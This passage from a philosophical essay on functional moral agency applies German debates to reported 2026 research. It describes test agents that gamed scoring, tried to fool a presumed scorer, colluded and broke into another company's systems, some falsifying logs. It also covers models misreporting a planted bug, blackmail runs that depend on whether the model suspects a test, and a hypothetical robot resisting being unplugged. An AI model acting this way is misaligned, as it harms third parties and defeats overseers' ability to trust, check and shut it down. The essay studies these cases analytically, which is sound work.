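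Even if both arguments were sound, they would only show that computers cannot simulate *everything* that humans think. Misselhorn claims that information processing can capture at least some aspects of moral behaviour. Loh's weak thesis is equally modest. In *Künstliche Intelligenz, Autonomie und Verantwortung* (2021), the theologian and ethicist Johannes Frühbauer quotes Loh as saying that weak AI is concerned with simulating *specific* abilities. A care system can weigh a patient's health against her wish to be left alone without understanding Gödel's theorem.

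### Is a simulated action an action?

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld distinguish between simulation and realisation. A well-known example from Searle illustrates the distinction, since a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. One could say that a simulated action is likewise not an action.

Whether a simulation of something is also the real thing depends on what is simulated. A simulated storm is not a real storm because it contains no water or moving air. But a pocket calculator that "simulates" addition really adds, because adding is just getting from numbers such as 7 and 5 to their sum. A chess program that simulates a good player also really wins games. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives round a ladybird acts outside any simulation, since it moves across a real carpet and leaves a real ladybird alive.

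Deniers can better reply that the movement is real but lacks what would make it an action. Some actions require more than the right outward result. A parrot that has learned the words "I promise" has not promised anything, and two actors who marry on stage are not married afterwards. An apology from a machine that regrets nothing looks much like the parrot's promise. The objection is strong for promising, apologising and forgiving.

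It is much weaker for steering, searching, choosing a route or blocking an opponent's attack, where success depends on what the agent gets done and how it selects the means. Acting for a moral reason lies in between. Those who think it mainly means registering what matters and responding to it will place it near the calculator. Others will say that a moral reason has to matter *to* the agent, and will group it with the apology. Misselhorn reserves this second sense for full moral agents.

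### Models of thinking

Markus Gabriel, a philosopher in Bonn, argues in *Der Sinn des Denkens* (2018) that artificial intelligence is a model of thinking, not thinking itself. A map of the Rhine is a model of a river, but it contains no water. Likewise, if an AI system is a model of human thought, it doesn't think.

Calling a system a model does not show that it isn't the real thing, because some models have the property in question. A model aeroplane, for example, can fly. Many AI systems are also not models of human thinking in the relevant sense. Frühbauer quotes Misselhorn's warning that artificial neural networks do not copy the structure of the brain one to one. They are mathematical models that borrow certain principles of organisation from it, and for many applications the biological details do not matter as long as the solution works. A minimax chess program is a poor model of a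 grandmaster's thinking because it searches through far more positions than any grandmaster could, but it still wins games.

Gabriel has another argument besides the comparison with maps. He regards thinking as a sense, like sight or hearing, and ties it to living beings. If that is right, a machine cannot think, whatever it is a model of. But this would rule out machine action only if acting requires thinking of this living kind. Misselhorn could give up the verb "think" and keep her chess program as an example, since she needs a search for suitable means and not a sense. She also has doubts about machine thought. In *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* she found that behaviour-based AI, which gives robots bodies and sensors, worked convincingly for movement and perception but had so far produced nothing convincing that people would usually call thinking.

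### Machines that want nothing

In *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens*, an essay for a wide public, Precht (2020) asks how AI affects the way people see themselves. He denies that machines want anything. An argument against functional agency based on this denial would be that whoever acts wants something, machines want nothing, and so machines do not act.

"Want" can have a stronger or a weaker sense. In the stronger sense, a being wants something if it matters to the being, so that failure hurts or disappoints it. No chess program wants to win in this sense, and neither Misselhorn nor Loh suggests otherwise. In the weaker sense, a system wants a result if it has a state that steers it towards that result and makes it look for another way when the first is blocked. The chess program does want to win in this sense, or at least quasi-wants to. The first premise is plausible only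 in the weaker sense, because a clerk who stamps a form with complete indifference still acts. The second premise is plausible only in the stronger sense, so the argument changes the meaning of "want" between its premises.

A supporter of Precht could answer that the clerk is indifferent only to the form. He still wants to keep his job, feed his children and get home by five, whereas a machine has no such wants. This difference is real and deep, and it explains why nobody can bribe or shame a chess program. But it concerns what an agent's ends mean to the agent, which Misselhorn already lists among the things that functional agents lack.

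The publisher's description of Precht's essay shows how hard it is to avoid the language of action. It describes a technology that does not merely run like an automaton but automates automation, and so intervenes in people's lives "selbsttätig" (of its own accord).

### Weber's argument from ascription

Weber works on technology assessment in Regensburg and starts from a different point than the three public philosophers. His chapter in the collection *Maschinenethik* has a title that translates as "Autonomy and morality as ascription: On the conceptual and substantive senselessness of a machine ethics". The editors, Rath, Krotz and Karmasin (2019), present it as a set of fundamental considerations that lead to this conclusion.

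The argument needs another premise to get from the claim that autonomy and morality are things people ascribe to the conclusion that machine ethics makes no sense. One possible premise is that whatever people merely ascribe is not really there, so a discipline that studies it has no object. But if morality in general is a matter of ascription, human ethics would then have no object either, and neither would the law, since people also ascribe ownership and guilt.

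A more promising link is that ascribing morality belongs to a practice in which people hold one another to account. Machines cannot take part in it, because they do not resent insults or answer reproaches. On that view, calling a vacuum cleaner moral would misapply a term that fits only participants in the practice. But this supports only the conclusion that machines are not members of the moral community, and so not full moral agents. Even if they are not, somebody must still decide how a care system should weigh health against privacy.

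Perhaps the most charitable reading of the denials is that this last task belongs to the ethics of the people who build machines, so the name "machine ethics" adds nothing. Rath and colleagues describe a similar position, on which machines are always a consequence of human actions and require no new ethical concepts. They themselves treat machine ethics as one field of applied ethics among others, which does not depart fundamentally from the principles of practical philosophy. Misselhorn's question of how to express moral norms in a form that a machine can process still needs an answer, even if it belongs to the ethics of engineering.

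Weber's premise is compatible with functional agency. Loh and the sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer build on ascription themselves. Tollon (2023), in *Artificial Systems: Entities or Agents?*, starts from almost the same premise as Weber but reaches a different conclusion. He argues that people ascribe agency because they want to know whether an agent is responsible for what it did, and that agency is not "out there" waiting to be discovered. He regards this as a reason to reframe the debate in practical terms, not to end it.

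Tollon's version is more awkward for Misselhorn than Weber's is. Misselhorn considers agency without responsibility the central mark of AI systems, but such agency has little use if the point of ascribing agency is to find out who is responsible. She could reply that people also ascribe agency for other purposes, such as predicting what a dog, a burglar or a chess program will do next.

The collection includes both defenders and critics. Loh opens the part on responsibility with an overview and Weber closes it. In between, Julchen Brieger argues that a machine cannot act in Kant's sense, which Misselhorn concedes. Werner Reichmann draws on Hannah Arendt to describe algorithms as "gewissenlos gewissenhaft" (conscientious without a conscience), a description that would also fit a functional moral agent well.

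### How much of this is about the word "act"?

The two camps agree on most of what machines lack today.

| Can machines ... | Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld | Misselhorn | Loh |
|---|---|---|---|
| be conscious? | no | no, and perhaps never | open, but not necessary for functional agency |
| choose their own ultimate ends? | no | no | not in the foreseeable future |
| bear moral responsibility? | no | no | not yet |
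| decide and pursue goals? | no, they only simulate this | yes, in a functional sense | yes, "as if" |

The disagreement is in the last row, and some of it is verbal. Rath and colleagues ask whether machines can "handeln" or only "agieren". Both verbs translate into English as "act", but *handeln* suggests intentional action, while *agieren* is closer to "operate". If Misselhorn claimed only that machines *agieren*, a denier might well not object. In slides from a 2018 talk, Misselhorn attributed to machines a "functional equivalent of moral action" (*moralisches Handeln*). Strictly speaking, this is a weaker claim than that machines act morally in a functional sense, because a functional equivalent of moral action need not be moral action.

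Frühbauer stays close to the weaker wording. He writes that a system that makes the decisions its designers programmed it to make does not yet act morally in the genuine sense, even if a great deal depends on the decision. Philosophers who deny that machines have agency could also accept this claim.

One can test how much of the dispute is verbal by asking both sides what a particular machine will do. Nida-Rümelin and Misselhorn would both expect the vacuum cleaner with the ethics module to stop for the beetle, though they would describe the stop differently. They might also disagree about future machines, because Nida-Rümelin's rejection of weak AI implies that software will never reproduce some kinds of human deliberation. This is a claim about what engineers can achieve, so agreeing on how to describe machines would not settle it.

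Some choices of words are still better than others. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier wants AI researchers to reserve "agent" for something that things can be "up to", which would bring the term nearer to its use in the philosophy of action. Her proposal doesn't settle the dispute, because the parties disagree about whether a move is up to the chess program. But it does identify what readers will expect from the word, which matters because engineers apply it freely.

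The deniers' best argument about vocabulary is the practical one that graded terms lose their gradations outside philosophy. A reader of *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* knows that a functional moral agent has no conscience, but a relative choosing a care robot may hear only "moral". People may then trust the machine more than it deserves, or excuse it when something goes wrong. A policy paper from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung describes a similar change in the word "autonomy", which used to mean that free people bind themselves to laws and now increasingly means that a technical system steers itself. Nida-Rümelin adds that talk of autonomous machines lets the humans behind them avoid blame, though this point is more about responsibility than agency.

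Misselhorn shares the worry, warning in her own paper for the same foundation that people all too easily mistake robots that seem autonomous and intelligent for beings with thoughts, motives and feelings like theirs. Caleb makes this mistake in *Ex Machina* when he believes the robot Ava's loving looks. The danger of misunderstanding is a good reason to say "functional" every time and to avoid "moral machine" in an advertisement, but it doesn't show that the theory is false or that the chess program doesn't search for a way to win. Denying that machines are agents can also mislead, since someone who hears that a machine is only a tool may expect it, like a shovel, to do only what its user has in mind.

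### Who reached the public?

The deniers had a large audience. The publisher Piper and a working group of the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences jointly presented *Digitaler Humanismus* to the public, and the book won the Bruno Kreisky Prize as the best political book of 2018. Italian and Korean translations followed, as did an updated and expanded paperback, *Was kann und darf Künstliche Intelligenz?* (Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld 2023). Precht's publisher advertised his essay with a line from the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, whose reviewer hoped it would help readers see through the hype about AI.

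Misselhorn and Loh also spoke outside university seminars. Misselhorn presented her view with the computer scientist Thom Frühwirth at a forum on the future of the media in March 2018. Loh was a guest on a podcast about "self-conscious AI", part of a research project on the suspicion that consciousness might be emerging in machines. A digital humanist would hardly have chosen the title of Loh and Wendland (2020), *Dass Roboter uns Emotionen vorgaukeln, kann sehr wichtig sein* ("It can be very important that robots fake emotions for us").

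A newspaper reader plausibly came across the denial first, because Nida-Rümelin and Precht were already famous for other things. But prizes and paperbacks are only evidence of an author's prominence. Showing that denial *dominated* the Feuilleton would require counting articles by position.

### Can a machine that wants nothing be dangerous?

People sometimes conclude from Precht's premise that we have nothing to fear from machines themselves, only from the people who use them. They reason that a machine would turn against humans only if it wanted power, revenge or at least survival, and that machines want nothing. Wheeler, who writes on machine autonomy, describes a related intuition behind dystopian stories, that a machine becomes a threat only when it is a fully autonomous agent. If that were right, we could judge how worried to be by how close machines are to full autonomy.

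The reassurance is justified for one kind of story, such as Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers rebel against their slavery and wipe out humanity. A machine that feels nothing will not rebel out of humiliation.

But a machine can do harm without resentment. Suppose Frau Vogel gets a more capable robot, which estimates how likely she is to take her tablets after each action it could take, and always picks the action with the highest estimate. The estimate is 60 per cent if it reminds her, 80 per cent if it calls her daughter, and 95 per cent if it locks the kitchen door until the pillbox is empty. So it locks the door. It has no wish to dominate Frau Vogel, but its calculation does not include her freedom of movement.

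The same procedure can produce something that looks like a survival instinct. A neighbour hears Frau Vogel calling and comes to unplug the robot. The robot estimates a 40 per cent probability that she will take her tablets if he succeeds, because nobody will remind her, and a 95 per cent probability if it keeps the front door shut. It keeps him out because being switched off scores lower, not because it fears being switched off.

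The example works only if the robot controls the doors, can foresee the effect of being unplugged, and has designers who left out something important. The old robot with the lamp met none of these conditions and was harmless. Having a will is not among these conditions. They are the kind of thing a functional account covers: which end the system pursues, which means it has available, and how well it searches among them.

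Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's own reading of *Ex Machina* supports this more than they seem to notice. Ava deceives Caleb, kills her maker Nathan and leaves Caleb locked in to starve. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that she has no consciousness or emotions, and cite as proof that the killing poses no moral problem for her. This is a poor argument, since some human murderers feel no remorse and are certainly conscious. But if they are right about her, the film shows a machine that pursues a goal with great skill and has no mental life, since Nathan programmed her to seek freedom and on their reading she only carries out her program. The film is fiction and proves nothing about real robots, but two prominent deniers evidently find the idea of such a machine intelligible.

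They also mention Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who takes such dangers seriously. He has warned of an AI arms race that could end with superintelligent software leaving its computer and spreading like an uncontrollable virus. The comparison fits because a virus spreads without wanting anything.

Lacking a will can make a machine more dangerous in one respect. Misselhorn discusses an example that Alex Leveringhaus, who writes on the ethics of autonomous weapons, takes from Michael Walzer. A soldier has a naked enemy in his sights. The laws of war allow him to shoot. He may find that he can't, because he sees a vulnerable human being and no longer an enemy, whereas a machine would fire without hesitation.

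Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld distance themselves from the "apocalyptics" because they trust human reason, and they want to strengthen human responsibility instead of handing decisions to software. In 2018, Misselhorn and Frühwirth argued instead that the more complex and autonomous machines become, the more they need to regulate their own behaviour, so engineers should give them some capacity for moral decisions. The remedies differ, but both would be of little use if only a machine with a will could do harm. Both would help in the case of Frau Vogel's robot, where a designer could take responsibility for the door lock and the robot could follow a rule that gives some weight to her freedom.

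## Do language models meet the conditions for functional moral agency?

The robot that locked Frau Vogel's kitchen door was imaginary, but companies now sell systems that search for means to an end across a wide range of tasks. Many of them are based on a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers then train the model further to respond as a helpful assistant. If they also connect it to tools, it can search the web, edit files or run code. The model writes a command, another program carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads next. Engineers call such a system an agent.

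Misselhorn's crisis chatbot closely resembles today's language models. The conclusions below come from applying her conditions to research from the summer of 2026, and should not be attributed to her or Loh.

### Operating without an operator

A chatbot that answers one question and then waits is hardly more autonomous than a chess program. With tools, the same model can take many steps between human instructions.

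Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe an extreme case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, which evaluates AI systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack. One agent sent hundreds of work assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on.

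These agents were clearly autonomous in the technical sense. They also changed their plans in response to what other agents had found out, and Misselhorn regards such adaptability as a higher degree of autonomy. People had started the agents and given them their tasks, but a robot vacuum cleaner also counts as autonomous in this sense even though its owner switches it on. Loh's ordering by algorithm has the same problem here as with the ladybird network, because developers can usually turn a language model's random choice of words on or off.

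### Explaining the agents by a motive

METR's investigators explain the attack by the agents' goals. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and within hours agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this seems to have been the main motive for the attack, rather than stealing the answers.

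The agents' belief was false, because as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have handed in their answers and passed, and someone who knew only the real scoring rules would have expected them to do that. Their behaviour over the following days makes sense only if one ascribes to them both the aim of getting a passing score and a mistaken belief about what stood in the way. This is stronger evidence of goal-directedness than a good chess move, which the actual position on the board can also explain.

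However, a passing score cannot have been the agents' only aim, because some ran experiments that risked ruining their own task so that the others could learn something. Wijk and colleagues ascribe to the agents a general inclination to help their "peers" and a belief that the group's research would be widely useful. That is plausible, but we could explain any behavior if we added a new motive for each surprising action. A better test would be to tell the agents that the scorer ignores how they got their answers and see whether they lose interest in the scorer. The investigators could not try this on the main model involved because they could not run it.

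The investigators also had far more material than they could read, about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and left much of the analysis to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7 per cent of the records, agents had falsified some of the commands shown, though only on a small scale in the cases the investigators noticed.

### Inner states in Claude

Dennett accepts an explanation by motives as enough, but Misselhorn also requires quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires inside the system. The agents' written reasoning doesn't establish that they have these, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong.

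In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the internal workings of the company's own Claude models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which pattern in these numbers makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. They took the derivative ∂*h′*/∂*h*, where *h* is the list at some layer and *h′* the list at the last layer, averaged it over a thousand texts, and worked out which words the result makes more likely. With this tool, which they call the Jacobian lens, they can read which words are active inside the model and remove a pattern or exchange it for another.

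For example, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" became active in the middle layers, although the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new pattern 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

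The state that stands for the spider therefore affects what the model infers. A belief should also be available for many different inferences, which the belief-like state in Frau Vogel's reminder robot was not. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The same replacement changed all three answers to the correct ones for China. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, animals, months and numbers, the method worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the replacement. It failed mostly where the original pattern was weak.

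Another experiment shows that such a state can be very unlike a human belief. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, which a person who thought the passage was French would not do. The state functions like a belief when the model answers questions and draws conclusions, but it does not affect other processing in the model. This is compatible with Misselhorn's account, because she says that functional moral agents have at most some of the functional relations found in full ones.

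The lens also gives only a list of active words. It can show that "John", "Mary" and "loves" are active, but not who loves whom. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may structure its contents in ways the lens does not detect. So the experiments do not establish that Claude has anything like Fodor's language of thought.

The evidence for quasi-desires is weaker. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then made it begin its answer with the option it had not preferred. The word "BUT" became strongly active inside the model, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model argued for the option it had been made to choose. When the forced opening was a factual error, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped. The model thus registered an objection to the option it had not preferred, but the objection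 had so little effect on its answer that the state behind it does not play much of a desire's role. The evidence for states that resemble intentions was stronger. In a simple game, the researchers swapped the patterns for repeating and for switching the previous choice, and the model's choice reversed.

None of this shows that Claude feels anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. The theory behind their paper's title was developed by the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they say that information is conscious when it enters a "global workspace", from which many processes in the brain can use it, and that consciousness is nothing more than this. They find several close parallels in Claude, but urge caution because it has no body and no lasting memory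 of past episodes, and its sense of self differs from a human one. If their theory is right, a machine could become conscious by acquiring the right functional organisation. Misselhorn could then no longer assume that quasi-beliefs lack consciousness however well they perform their function.

### Recognising what matters morally

In another test, a user tells Claude about taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol and adds that the pain is gone. The larger dose is a dangerous overdose. While Claude was still processing this sentence, before any request from the user, the lens showed "safe" and "safely" for the smaller dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger one. In an earlier version of the model, not yet trained as an assistant, the lens showed words like "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

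Misselhorn discusses an old difficulty for moral machines, the philosophical version of the frame problem. Almost any new piece of information may matter, so it is hard to specify in advance what a system should pay attention to. A conventional program for answering questions about painkillers would need a rule about doses, and another for a user who mentions that a child has found the packet. A language model can take such details into account without anyone having listed them.

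Grief is another example. When Frau Vogel's sister died, the reminder robot had no state that could represent this. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude nine messages in which someone mentioned a recent death while asking a practical question, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. Words such as "grief" and "sympathy" became active while the model was still processing the message, more so than in the version without assistant training.

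Nine messages are a small sample, though, and the experiment shows only that the words were active, not that they changed the reply. The version without assistant training also answered with condolences. For the model, "dangerous" may also be as much a medical category as a moral one. The Hugging Face incident is a clearer case of recognising a moral feature as such. The agents joined in the attack even though, according to METR's investigators, they realised that it was outside their task and unethical.

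### Acting because of it

This is a problem for Misselhorn's view that machines cannot so far recognise the moral option and decide against it, an ability she connects with free will. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for some time before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them quickly took part. Their moral recognition may have been only words, but the incident can also be explained without assuming that or free will. A system that gives little weight to a moral consideration and a lot to helping its peers will register the moral consideration and still help its peers. If this explanation is right, knowingly doing wrong, in a functional sense, requires less than Misselhorn supposes.

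The agents may still have been moral agents, since people who knowingly do wrong are moral agents too. Misselhorn requires that a system be able to act because of moral information, so we need a case in which such information changes what the system does.

Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They took 27 long records in which an agent had looked for a software bug, failed to find one and planted one itself. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 continue from there and write a short progress report. Another language model graded the reports from 0, for openly admitting this, to 1, for presenting the planted bug as real. In a second test, Haiku played 100 professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks so that clients pay more.

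Between two rounds of testing, the researchers interrupted the model during other tasks with questions such as what the most honest thing to do would be, and trained it only on thoughtful answers to these questions. Nobody asked it to reflect during the tests, but words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more active inside the trained model. The researchers then removed the patterns for such words and repeated the tests.

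| Average dishonesty score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Planted bug, ethical words removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Hidden instructions, ethical words removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the planted-bug test, removing the patterns undid most of the trained model's improvement but did not affect the untrained model. This suggests that the removal did not simply damage the model's ability to write honest reports. The trained model was more honest because states associated with honesty were active, which comes close to meeting Misselhorn's requirement that behaviour result from moral information processing. The second test's result is less clear, because removing the patterns also made the untrained model worse and the trained model kept part of its improvement.

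One reason for caution is that Anthropic was studying its own models, and a language model did the grading. Another is that the word "honest" may work inside Claude like an instruction about style, much as "formal" might make it write longer sentences. This is the old problem of what it means to process a moral feature *as such*, which no experiment of this kind can settle alone.

A further experiment recalls Kant's prudent merchant, who is honest because it is good for business. Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that discovers from emails that a manager is having an affair and is about to shut it down. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail, but in 71 per cent of them it said in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it said this in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13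 of 180. In those 13 runs, it seems that only the suspicion of a test had been stopping the model from attempting blackmail. In the large majority of runs it still refused and gave ethical reasons.

So a version of Claude can at least sometimes behave better because of states that represent moral considerations. If Misselhorn's crisis chatbot is a functional moral agent in a basic sense, it would be hard to deny that Claude is one in these cases. The OpenAI agents are better evidence of autonomy and of pursuing a goal over several days, but nobody has published comparable tests of what made them act. The conclusion about language models in general therefore combines evidence from different systems.

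### Two claims from 2017 and 2022

In 2022, Misselhorn wrote that the moral reasoning of artificial systems was "to date highly domain specific". This was true of the care systems she discussed, but it no longer describes language models well. The 100 roles in the deception test included a medical consultant and someone who checks the safety of rocket launches, and one course of training made the same model more honest both on that test and in reports about software. But both tests concern honesty, so they don't show that the model would be equally good at sharing out a scarce medicine or deciding when to break a promise. A model can also cover many domains without reasoning well in them.

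The training resembles what Misselhorn calls a hybrid approach, in which designers give a system a framework of values and the system learns to apply it in particular situations. She considered such approaches promising but still at an early stage. In the Anthropic experiment, the framework was a set of principles from the document the company calls Claude's constitution.

Loh wrote in 2017 that ideas of machines taking over the world because they can manipulate their own parameters without restriction remain "irreale Utopien" (unreal utopias), since even non-determined algorithms cannot produce every conceivable result.

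The reason is correct, but it does not support the conclusion. Humans have taken over most of the planet without being able to rewrite their brains at will. A machine would likewise need only enough ability to overcome the obstacles it faces, not unlimited freedom. The agents in the Hugging Face incident became more effective by sharing tools, dividing up work and using what others had discovered, without rewriting themselves. The investigators think a single agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the things they did together.

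A model can also contribute more to changes in its own parameters than Loh's picture suggests. In the honesty experiment, researchers trained Haiku 4.5 on reflections it had written itself. People chose the principles, ran the training and decided when to stop, so this was far from unrestricted self-modification. Loh was right that no known system is capable of that, but whether machines could take control depends on much more than that ability.

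### Tools, partners and artists

Some German-speaking philosophers look less at what a machine is and more at how people deal with it. Anna Strasser is interested in cases that fall between using a tool and acting with a partner. Writing software with a language model is plausibly such a case. The model may suggest a better design than the one its user had in mind, which an ordinary tool never does, but the user cannot hurt its feelings by ignoring the suggestion, as they could with a human partner.

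Being in between in this sense is different from being a functional moral agent. A program could be a useful partner in writing a birthday poem without registering anything moral, and a machine could spare beetles in an empty house without having a partner. Misselhorn also places machines in between, but stresses what is missing from the relationship. Some systems are more engaging than dolls because they take the initiative, seem to have inner states and express needs, but she argues that they cannot recognise and care about the person in front of them as a friend does.

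In her 2023 book *Künstliche Intelligenz – das Ende der Kunst?* ("Artificial intelligence: the end of art?"), she holds that generative AI systems, which produce texts and images, can make certain aesthetic decisions but cannot create art in the proper sense, because they cannot bear aesthetic responsibility for their products.

One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows what a very small aesthetic decision might look like. Claude had to complete a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the pattern for "fight" was already active, and the line ended in "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The model had picked the rhyme in advance and chosen the words before it to fit.

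In Misselhorn's view, machines make decisions in both art and morality but bear no responsibility for them. She concludes that a machine's poem is therefore not art, yet she still counts the machine as a moral agent in the functional sense. She could defend this difference by saying that "art" refers to a finished work that somebody must take responsibility for, whereas "agent" describes what a system can do. Someone who thinks that a moral decision also requires somebody to take responsibility for it will find the comparison with art more convincing than her account of moral agency.

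## Who is responsible for what a functional agent does?

According to Misselhorn, a machine can act without being responsible for what it does. A care system can even act on moral information, but it cannot be blamed for its actions, whereas a pharmacist who hands over the wrong tablets is the first person to blame. Misselhorn believes this has fundamental ethical consequences. One is that a machine might do serious harm for which nobody is responsible.

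### The conditions that machines fail

In her paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Misselhorn names four conditions for moral responsibility: free will, causality, intention and knowledge. A pharmacist who gives a customer tablets is responsible if he acted of his own free will, if the customer would not have got them without him, if he meant to hand them over or at least accepted what might follow, and if he knew the consequences. Knowledge includes what he could have foreseen or found out with reasonable effort, so failing to read the labels does not excuse him.

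Misselhorn thinks it undisputed that machines do not meet all four conditions, since they have no free will and it is problematic to ascribe intention and knowledge to them. The paper's summary also lists causality as missing, but the main argument does not repeat this claim. It would be hard to defend, because the kitchen door would have stayed open if Frau Vogel's more capable robot had not locked it.

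Misselhorn's caution about intention and knowledge fits the rest of her theory. A machine with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires has something that plays the role of knowledge and intention, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently even registered that the attack was unethical. But Misselhorn does not treat functional equivalents as enough for responsibility, as she does for agency. If she did, only the lack of free will would protect such a system from blame. Her 2022 essay adds the lack of consciousness to the reasons why machines cannot be responsible.

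One can argue that responsibility should have a higher standard than agency. A state that works like a belief is enough to predict what a machine will do, but people who blame someone expect that person to understand the reproach, regret the deed and perhaps make amends. A vacuum cleaner that kills a ladybird can do none of these things, so its owner cannot punish it by shutting it in a cupboard.

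### Robert Sparrow's three conditions

A machine's inability to be responsible becomes a problem only when using the machine also undermines the responsibility of the people around it. A hammer doesn't create this problem, because the person who swings it can be responsible. Misselhorn takes this argument from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, who published "Killer Robots", an article on autonomous weapons, in 2007. She also credits him with the term "responsibility gap", although Andreas Matthias had used it three years earlier in the title of an article about learning machines.

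According to Sparrow, a gap opens when an autonomous weapon breaks the laws of war and three things are true:

1. Nobody intentionally programmed or manipulated it to break them.
2. Nobody could foresee that it would.
3. No human had control over it once the operation had begun.

The first condition removes intention and the second removes knowledge. The third does not quite remove causality as Misselhorn defines it, because nothing would have happened if the commander had not launched the weapon. But he could no longer prevent the result. So none of the programmers, commanders or operators are responsible, and the machine cannot be responsible either.

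Misselhorn distinguishes Sparrow's case from the problem of collective action, in which so many people share responsibility that hardly any seems to be left for each of them. War always has that problem, with or without robots. In Sparrow's case, no one bears any responsibility. Sparrow holds that killing in war is permissible only if someone is responsible for it, and he therefore rejects such weapons.

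Misselhorn thinks the argument also applies to other fields, especially self-driving vehicles. Suppose a driverless minibus mistakes a reflection in a shop window for open road and hits a pedestrian. Nobody programmed it to hit people, years of tests did not reveal the fault, and no one on board had a brake. All three conditions hold, so the pedestrian's family will find no one to blame.

The second condition matters most, and it is harder to meet than it seems. The designers of Frau Vogel's robot did not intend it to lock her in, but with reasonable effort they could have foreseen that a robot with control of the doors might do so. Her case therefore leaves no responsibility gap, even though nobody wanted the result or was watching.

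A critic might go further and argue that there can never be a responsibility gap, because a manufacturer that sells a machine whose behavior it knows it cannot predict has accepted the risk. Misselhorn's own condition of intention covers people who accept a consequence without aiming at it. A driver who speeds through fog is responsible for the collision, even though he could not foresee which car he would hit.

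However, a careful driver on a clear day also accepts some risk, and hardly anyone blames her if she hits a child who runs out from between two parked vans. If the minibus company tested its vehicle as thoroughly as anyone could expect, it resembles the careful driver. The death is then an accident, and people had to live with accidents long before there were robots. An insurer can compensate the family without finding anybody guilty. Sparrow's argument is more compelling in war because killing is a weapon's purpose and not a side effect, so calling such a killing an accident is much less satisfactory.

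### Why pressing a button is not enough

An obvious remedy is to keep a human in charge. Misselhorn describes three arrangements that military planners distinguish. A human *in the loop* operates the system and makes every decision, perhaps by remote control. A human *on the loop* monitors the system while it works by itself in real time, and can intervene at any moment. Humans *out of the loop* can do neither.

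Ronald Arkin, who designs an ethics module for autonomous weapons, wants to make sure that a human always takes responsibility. His design includes a "responsibility advisor". Before an operation, it informs the operators that they are morally responsible and prompts them to accept this by entering their names and duty numbers. A single person can veto an attack the system has selected, but an operator who wants to order an attack it has ruled out needs authorisation from a second identified person.

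In principle, this closes Sparrow's gap, since somebody has control after the operation starts and has agreed in advance to answer for it. Misselhorn doubts that it does in practice. An operator would have to watch a screen attentively for hours and then decide within seconds. The operator learns about the situation from the system itself, so without independent information there may be no rational way to question the system's judgement. The system has also passed a series of quality controls, which gives the operator a reason to trust it over their own doubts.

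Suppose the screen shows what looks like an armed man on a roof, and the system recommends an attack. The operator thinks the long object in his hands might be a broom. She has no second camera, she knows the system did better than people in every test, and the man will be out of sight in four seconds. She can press the veto button, but she has hardly any basis for deciding whether to do so. Misselhorn concludes that someone may accept responsibility nominally without actually being responsible. In her view, this problem arises even for systems with a human in the loop, and it supports human rights organisations' demand for *meaningful* control.

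She also argues that it would be unfair to hold the operator wholly responsible. At least part of the responsibility, and perhaps the main part, should go to the programmers, whose algorithms determine what the system does. The operator is responsible only in the weaker sense of not having stopped the system.

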